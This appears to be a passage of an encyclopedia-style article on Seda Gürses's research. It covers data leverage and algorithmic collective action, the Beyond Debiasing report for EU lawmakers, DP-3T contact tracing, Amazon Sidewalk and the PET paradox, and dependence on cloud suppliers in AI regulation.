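In *Data Leverage*, Vincent, Li and colleagues (2021) credit POTs as an influence and examine the bargaining power people have because technology companies depend on the public's data. People can withhold or delete their data (a "data strike"), poison it with misleading entries, or give it to a competitor ("conscious data contribution"). The aim is broader than in most POTs, since a group might threaten a data strike over privacy or working conditions without wanting any particular change in an algorithm's output.

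A small data strike barely affects a company with plenty of data, but giving the same data to a small competitor could help it a lot. A few people can have a large effect by poisoning data, but this takes time and often technical skill, so people who are already privileged are best placed to do it. If the company detects and deletes the false data, the participants have in effect gone on strike. Vincent and colleagues don't settle whether poisoning is legal, and they note that laws such as the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act might apply. Residents who file false reports therefore run a legal risk that a town doesn't run when it changes its own speed limits.

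According to *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025), data leverage led in turn to algorithmic collective action, the mathematical study of how coordinated users can steer a machine learning model. In an experiment in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), users added one song to a sample of the playlists used to train a recommender. The system then recommended the song more often, while other users' recommendations stayed largely the same. This somewhat eases the worry that such tactics shift harm onto others, although promoting a song is a much milder aim than redirecting traffic.

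Like the credit-scoring POT, that strategy works only if the provider retrains its model on the altered data. *Test-Time Collective Action* (Bhange, Aïvodji and Creager, 2026) removes the need for retraining. Members of a group pool what they learn from querying an image classifier, then adjust the images they submit so that the existing model makes fewer mistakes on the people or categories it serves badly. The method closed most of the accuracy gap in benchmark tests. It applies where the group and the provider both want correct answers, which is not the case for Leonia's residents and Waze.

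Kulynych, one of the original authors, has become more doubtful about direct resistance. In *Who Owns Robustness?*, an invited talk at a 2025 workshop on algorithmic collective action, he said that the arms race structurally favours the system's owner. He proposed using the same technical tools for audits. For example, an outsider could check whether a credit-scoring system would refuse an applicant no matter what the applicant changed. Audits lose the attraction of POTs, that people can act without waiting for anyone, because an audit only helps if a court, a regulator or public pressure makes the provider respond.

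### What *Beyond Debiasing* told EU lawmakers

Gürses took the critique of fairness to lawmakers. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights organisations, commissioned a report from Agathe Balayn and Gürses in Delft. According to Computer Weekly's *AI cannot be regulated by technical measures alone*, the 155-page report came out on 21 September 2021, five months after the European Commission proposed its AI Act. EDRi reviewed the report but did not adopt it as its own position.

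In *Beyond Debiasing*, Balayn and Gürses (2021) reviewed six European policy documents, including the Commission's proposal. They describe all six as EU documents, although one came from the Council of Europe, a separate organisation. All six documents called for less biased datasets but gave little guidance on how to produce or check them. The documents also tended to use "discrimination" as if it meant the same as unequal access or structural inequality.

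The documents treated debiasing, the use of statistical methods to reduce differences between groups, as a more settled technique than it was. Different definitions of fairness can conflict. Suppose 80 of 100 applicants in one group would repay a loan, and 50 of 100 in another. A perfect model would accept only those who would repay, so it would make no errors but would accept the groups at different rates. To equalise the rates, the bank would have to refuse people who would repay or lend to people who would not. A law that simply requires debiasing leaves the choice between these aims to the provider. Balayn and Gürses describe this as "shifting political problems into the domain of design", where companies dominate.

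Debiasing also conflicted with privacy, because a company can't compare error rates between ethnic groups unless it knows or guesses people's ethnicity. The Commission's proposal would have let providers process such sensitive data to detect and correct bias. Balayn and Gürses recommended hard limits on this access and warned against increasing surveillance of minorities in the name of debiasing. Such limits would make some audits harder, including the independent ones they wanted lawmakers to promote.

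They supported debiasing for the narrow uses that suit it, but their main demand was that the law limit providers' discretion. They wanted people affected by a system to be able to trigger independent audits, contest the system and seek redress, and in some cases have it banned. Auditors should assess whether the system's goal is acceptable as well as whether its errors fall evenly. EDRi's *If AI is the problem, is debiasing the solution?* drew the same conclusion for the AI Act negotiations, that some systems should not be used however well they perform.

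Balayn and Gürses also objected that policymakers treated AI as a packaged product. A developer may check a dataset for bias, but another company can later retrain the resulting model and use it for a different task. Balayn and Gürses therefore wanted audits to cover the whole supply chain and each setting in which an organisation uses the service. A school or hospital that adopts AI may also come to depend on a large technology company's machines for its daily work, even if the model treats every group alike. For this reason, their report ​called for lawmakers to give such organisations rights of redress against their suppliers and to fund research on the computational infrastructures those suppliers control.

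## The Delft research on clouds, devices and AI regulation

Gürses's main research in Delft is about the dependence on large technology companies that *Beyond Debiasing* warned of. Gürses uses the term computational infrastructure for clouds together with the phones and other devices tied to them. A few companies control this infrastructure, and other companies use it to produce software. TU Delft's *The Programmable Infrastructures Project* singles out Amazon, Microsoft, Apple and Google. The term includes phones because they rely on remote servers for much of what they do, and because the company that makes their operating system can change them at any time with an update.

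Gürses, Dobbe and Poon explain the thinking behind the project in an introductory text for their March 2020 seminar, which appears in TU Delft's *Seminar on Programmable Infrastructures*. They contrast computational infrastructure with "common infrastructure" such as railways, water systems, hospitals and schools. Technology companies promise that a digital layer will make common infrastructure as easy to reconfigure as software. The project is about what happens to democratic control when public bodies accept this offer. If a city builds on standard cloud functions, its own engineers may no longer be able to test a system from end to end. Sometimes a service also arrives without the city choosing it. Uber and Google Maps reached the streets through their apps' users, so the usual safeguard of contract conditions may not help.

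The group around Gürses is small and draws on several disciplines. TU Delft's *Programmable Infrastructures Project*, an undated team page, lists Balayn, the economist Donald Jay Bertulfo, the anthropologist Corinne Cath, the computer scientist Nishant Shankar and Thijmen van Gend, who started as a teaching assistant on a course about clouds. It also lists Poon and Femke Snelting as collaborators. The funding comes partly from Fondation Botnar, a Swiss foundation, and partly from the Dutch research council NWO through AlgoSoc, a research programme on public values in an "algorithmic society".

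Delft and Tilburg University run a strand of AlgoSoc on the administration of justice from 2023 to 2026. Cath works on it with Gürses and Linnet Taylor of Tilburg. AlgoSoc's *Ecology of programmable infrastructures in the context of the administration of justice* criticises public bodies for usually discussing the cloud as a matter of data protection and digital sovereignty. A court could satisfy both concerns by keeping encrypted files on servers in its own country, and still have to reorganise its work whenever the supplier changed its software or prices. The researchers want to know how clouds and mobile devices change such institutions, and whether existing digital policy addresses those changes.

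The project was still active in 2026. Its main recent publication is *The PET Paradox* by van Gend, Bertulfo and Gürses (2026), which examines an Amazon network and appeared in the *Proceedings on Privacy Enhancing Technologies*. The three also presented it at the Digital Competition Conference in February 2026, when van Gend was already working at TNO, a Dutch research organisation. Bertulfo and Gürses's 2026 work on power over software production is part of the same line of research.

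### Contact tracing in 2020

Gürses encountered an early and uncomfortable example of computational infrastructure during the pandemic. People with Covid-19 could infect others before they had symptoms, and they could not name the strangers who had sat near them on a train. The DP-3T team wanted phones to warn those strangers without a central record. The white paper *Decentralized Privacy-Preserving Proximity Tracing* (Troncoso, Payer and colleagues, 2020) offered three versions of the protocol. Gürses is one of the 34 researchers it lists as contributors and the only one from TU Delft, though the list doesn't show who did which part.

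In the simplest version, each phone starts with a secret random number called a seed. Every day it replaces the seed by running it through a hash function, a calculation that is easy to do forwards and practically impossible to reverse:

SK_t = H(SK_{t−1})

Here SK_t is the seed for day t and H is the hash function. From each day's seed the phone derives a list of short-lived identifiers, which it broadcasts over Bluetooth in random order. A phone that switches identifiers every 15 minutes uses 96 a day. Nearby phones store the identifiers they receive, along with the date and the signal strength, which roughly indicates distance.

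When a user tests positive, the health authority authorises her phone to upload the seed for the first day on which she was contagious. Other phones download that seed and repeat the calculation to get every identifier her phone has broadcast since that day, but they can't work out earlier ones. Each phone compares the results with its own records and warns its owner if the two phones were close for long enough. Her phone then picks a new random seed so that nobody can use the old one to keep tracking her. The server only passes seeds along and receives no information about who was near her or who was warned.

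A weakness of this version is that once a seed is public, anyone can tell that all the patient's identifiers came from the same phone. A chain of shops that had logged Bluetooth signals could follow a diagnosed customer from one branch to another. In the best-known criticism, *Analysis of DP3T* (April 2020), the cryptographer Serge Vaudenay warned that others might identify sick people who reported their diagnosis, discover private meetings, or force users to hand over the data on their phones.

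The day before Vaudenay's report, the designers had published a second version that dealt with the linking problem. In it, each identifier gets its own random seed, and the server publishes patients' identifiers in a scrambled form that lets a phone check whether it has encountered one without seeing the whole list. Patients can also leave out identifiers from particular times, such as Friday night. However, every phone has to download more data. In their May white paper, Troncoso and colleagues accepted that in some versions a snooper could still track diagnosed users within range of the snooper's own Bluetooth receivers. They argued that nobody could track anyone else, and that a government that seized the server would find almost nothing useful.

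That is a good answer to the fear of mass surveillance by a state, but a weaker one to Vaudenay's fear of a curious neighbour or employer. *Centralized or Decentralized?* (Vaudenay, 2020) compared centralised and decentralised approaches and concluded that neither gave enough privacy.

Both sides of this dispute depended on Apple and Google, whose operating systems had 99% of the relevant market. A tracing app has to keep using Bluetooth while the phone is in its owner's pocket, and the companies did not let apps do this continuously, citing privacy and performance. They then built a protocol much like DP-3T into their operating systems and let health authorities' apps use it. A ministry that preferred a central register could still commission its own app, but that app would face the old limits on Bluetooth. Van Gend and colleagues argue that the companies thus settled a public controversy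 on their own terms and gained a say in public health decisions.

Apple and Google controlled even small technical choices. The third version of DP-3T has phones draw a fresh random seed for each time window, and Troncoso and colleagues recommended windows of two or four hours. They described Apple and Google's design as the same idea with a full-day window, which lets a snooper link much more data. Health authorities that adopted the companies' framework got the longer window with it.

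The framework quickly put a privacy-protective design on a huge number of phones, and it seems to have worked. ETH Board's *Contact-tracing apps prove that they save lives* reports an estimate that the British app, which used the protocol, prevented between 300,000 and 600,000 cases in about three months of 2020. Troncoso took this as evidence that strong privacy is compatible with controlling an epidemic. The estimate supports that, but it doesn't show whether an app with a central register would have prevented more cases or fewer. But in *Lessons from SwissCovid*, Vaudenay and Vuagnoux (2020) reported that attackers could trigger false warnings in the Swiss app, which ran on the same framework, and could trace its users.

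### Amazon Sidewalk

Sidewalk let Gürses study the same pattern from the inside, through the companies that had to build on someone else's infrastructure. If a sensor on a garden gate is out of range of its owner's wifi, Sidewalk lets it send a message to a neighbour's Ring doorbell. The doorbell forwards the message over the neighbour's internet connection to Amazon's cloud, AWS, where the sensor's maker collects it. Amazon encrypts the traffic in three layers and keeps changing or disguising identifiers. The neighbour learns nothing about the sensor, and Amazon says it can't read the message.

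Amazon announced Sidewalk in September 2019 after a pilot with 700 devices in Los Angeles. Commentators objected on privacy grounds, and a year later Amazon published a white paper on the network's privacy and security. In June 2021 it sent out an update that turned Echo speakers and Ring devices across the United States into gateways, which other people's devices could connect through, unless their owners opted out. Echo owners had received an email a month earlier, and a notice appeared in the app seven days before the change. Customers had already bought the gateways and paid for the electricity and wifi, so Amazon did not have to build a network of masts. Amazon said the network covered over 90% of the US population in March 2023 and 95% in January 2024. In February 2026 it turned customers' devices in Canada and Mexico into gateways in the same way.

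The study grew out of van Gend's master's thesis, *Privacy* (2024), which Bertulfo and Gürses coached. Van Gend, Bertulfo and Gürses (2024) released a preprint of *The PET Paradox* that December. They read Amazon's technical documents, policies and marketing, along with press coverage, and asked four outside experts to check their understanding of the technology. They also searched for every outside manufacturer that had adopted Sidewalk and found sixteen. Of the 94 executives and senior engineers they invited, eight agreed to an interview, each from a different adopter. A ninth interviewee came from the industry around a rival protocol.

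Half of all known adopters is good coverage for a study of this kind, but the sample is small, and companies that chose Sidewalk probably think better of it than those that did not. The researchers acknowledge these limits. They approached thirteen Amazon employees, but none replied, and they did not survey owners of Echo and Ring devices or measure how the protocol behaves.

They found in the documents that encryption hides the content of messages, but Amazon can still see who made a device, where it is, how full its battery is, how often it sends messages and how often its connections fail. Amazon could use this information to learn which products sell and how people use them. Two interviewees recalled that Amazon had used data about sellers on its shopping site to copy popular products. Five were not worried, because they trusted their patents or brand, or didn't expect Amazon to enter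 their line of business. In January 2026 Ring announced Sidewalk sensors that resemble those of existing manufacturers, though van Gend and colleagues don't claim that Amazon copied them.

This is one half of the PET paradox, the claim that privacy-enhancing technologies (PETs) meant to reduce a company's power can increase it when that company controls the infrastructure. Amazon protected some of the data, which helped to calm objections, and could then turn millions of household devices into a network that produces new kinds of data. The evidence for the calming effect is mostly the timing of the announcements, which one interviewee interpreted the same way. But a company that simply took the criticism seriously might have published the same white paper. There is stronger evidence that the protection was narrow. The digital rights group EFF thought Sidewalk was carefully designed but still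 called its lack of protection against abuse "a glaring hole". One of the first outside products on the network was the Tile tracker, and a later lawsuit alleged that the tracker's connection to Sidewalk had been vital in enabling a woman's former partner to stalk her.

The other half concerns device makers, who have to put secret keys into every device on the production line to use Sidewalk's encryption. The manufacturer buys a special security module, sends it to Amazon for programming, then ships it to the factory and connects it to a computer there, but many factories have no computers on the line. The manufacturer also has to share a log of the devices it makes, choose from five approved development kits and, according to one interviewee, use FreeRTOS, an operating system maintained by AWS. Memory requirements raise the price of the hardware, which is a problem especially for cheap consumer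 goods such as lights. Some makers had no room left in their devices for a competing network's software.

Once a device is on sale, its maker must still supply security updates for at least four years, pass on Amazon's own updates within a set time, and route all traffic through AWS, even if it would prefer another company's cloud. The terms forbid the maker to monitor how well Amazon's side is working. Amazon can also change the rules, as it did in early 2024 when it introduced a daily limit on messages. Amazon doesn't apply the rules evenly. One interviewee's company skipped part of the approval process because somebody there knew a person leading Sidewalk. When another company was about to withdraw, Amazon wrote custom software for it, and its devices don't use the full security scheme.

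Van Gend and colleagues acknowledge that these demands raised standards in an industry with a poor security record. They also found that AWS gave manufacturers something they wanted, the ability to repair and update devices remotely. Some joined mainly to stay on good terms with Amazon, and one compared this to "befriending the giant". Amazon sells these manufacturers' products or runs their servers.

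It is less clear how much of this control comes from the PETs. The keys and special chips plainly come from them, but the mandatory cloud and approval process look more like what any owner of a closed network might demand, with or without encryption. The researchers' own comparison with Nebula, a research protocol that uses phones as gateways, supports this. Nebula hides more from the central operator than Sidewalk does and leaves manufacturers free to choose a cloud, so strong privacy doesn't require Amazon's terms. However, Nebula only carries messages from a device to its maker, and sending updates in the other direction is harder to do privately.

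The pattern also appears elsewhere. Apple made hundreds of millions of its products report the location of nearby lost items, and makers of rival trackers can join that network only if their devices don't use the makers' own networks at the same time. Apple also began requiring apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps, but it kept tracking users across its own, and its share of the advertising market tripled. Google had less success when it tried to replace third-party cookies in Chrome, even though much of the world uses that browser. Competition authorities objected that the replacement would favour Google's own advertising business, and by late 2025 Google had dropped most of it.

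Van Gend and colleagues conclude that PET designers, who habitually ask what an attacker could learn, should also ask which company will install the technology, what else it controls, and whether the same update channel could later weaken the protection. The three also want the law to stop manufacturers from using people's devices to do work for other customers.

### The postal chatbot

In *Misguided*, Balayn and Gürses (2024) apply this way of thinking to the law on AI. Their example is a person asking the national post office about a missing parcel. Years ago, someone at a counter would have answered. Later, websites with lists of frequently asked questions saved money but left people without help if their problem wasn't on the list. Older people and those without the right technology found this particularly hard. The post office first had such software built for it and later rented it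 from specialist companies. Regulators took little interest in any of this until the post office added an AI chatbot.

The post office might rent the chatbot from Salesforce, which has adjusted a language model with some of the post office's data. Salesforce might rent the underlying model from OpenAI. OpenAI relies on crowdworkers to label data, on Microsoft's cloud to train the model and on Nvidia's chips. If OpenAI updates its model and Salesforce misses the change, the chatbot may start giving nonsense answers about parcels, or answer some groups of customers and not others. The post office may not know where the fault lies, and it probably can't make OpenAI reverse the update.

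Balayn and Gürses trace the problem to agile production, in which companies keep changing a service while it is in use. They see AI models as another product of this system and want the law to regulate the environments in which companies produce software, whatever technique comes next. They also fear that rules for trustworthy AI would favour the largest companies, which are best placed to coordinate a long chain of suppliers.

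The argument about dependence is convincing, and it would hold for a chatbot with no AI in it. The piece is less convincing as a case against regulating models. Balayn and Gürses concede that models cause harms of their own, including invented answers, bias, leaks of private data and copyright infringement. A fault in one model can reach thousands of services at once. The post office and Salesforce can test for it, but only OpenAI can retrain the model, so a duty on OpenAI is the most efficient place to start. If the post office ran a freely available model on its own computers, it would avoid the big clouds but still have the model's faults, such as bias. Balayn and Gürses also wrote that advances in AI hardly counted as technical breakthroughs, which was doubtful in 2024 and is hard to defend now that the technology has advanced further.

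Balayn and Gürses also don't propose particular rules for production environments, such as requiring suppliers to give notice before an update or to keep the old version available for a year. This makes it difficult to compare the costs of their approach with those of the one they criticise. Lawmakers could also adopt both approaches.

Some of Balayn and Gürses's complaints about the EU's AI Act hold up better than others. They credit it with dividing responsibility along "value chains". The Act requires makers of general-purpose models to keep documentation up to date for companies that build on them, which should help Salesforce. But it doesn't oblige OpenAI to keep an old model running for a post office that depends on it. The Act's stricter duties, such as monitoring a system after release, apply to high-risk uses, and answering questions about parcels probably isn't one. Balayn and Gürses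 go too far when they describe police and migration authorities as exempt. The Act classes many of these authorities' uses of AI as high-risk, with exceptions to some of the duties.

According to the National Law Review, the amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 and banned apps that generate fake nude images. Neither change addresses the main complaint, that the Act's monitoring rules may not be able to keep up with software that its makers change every few weeks.
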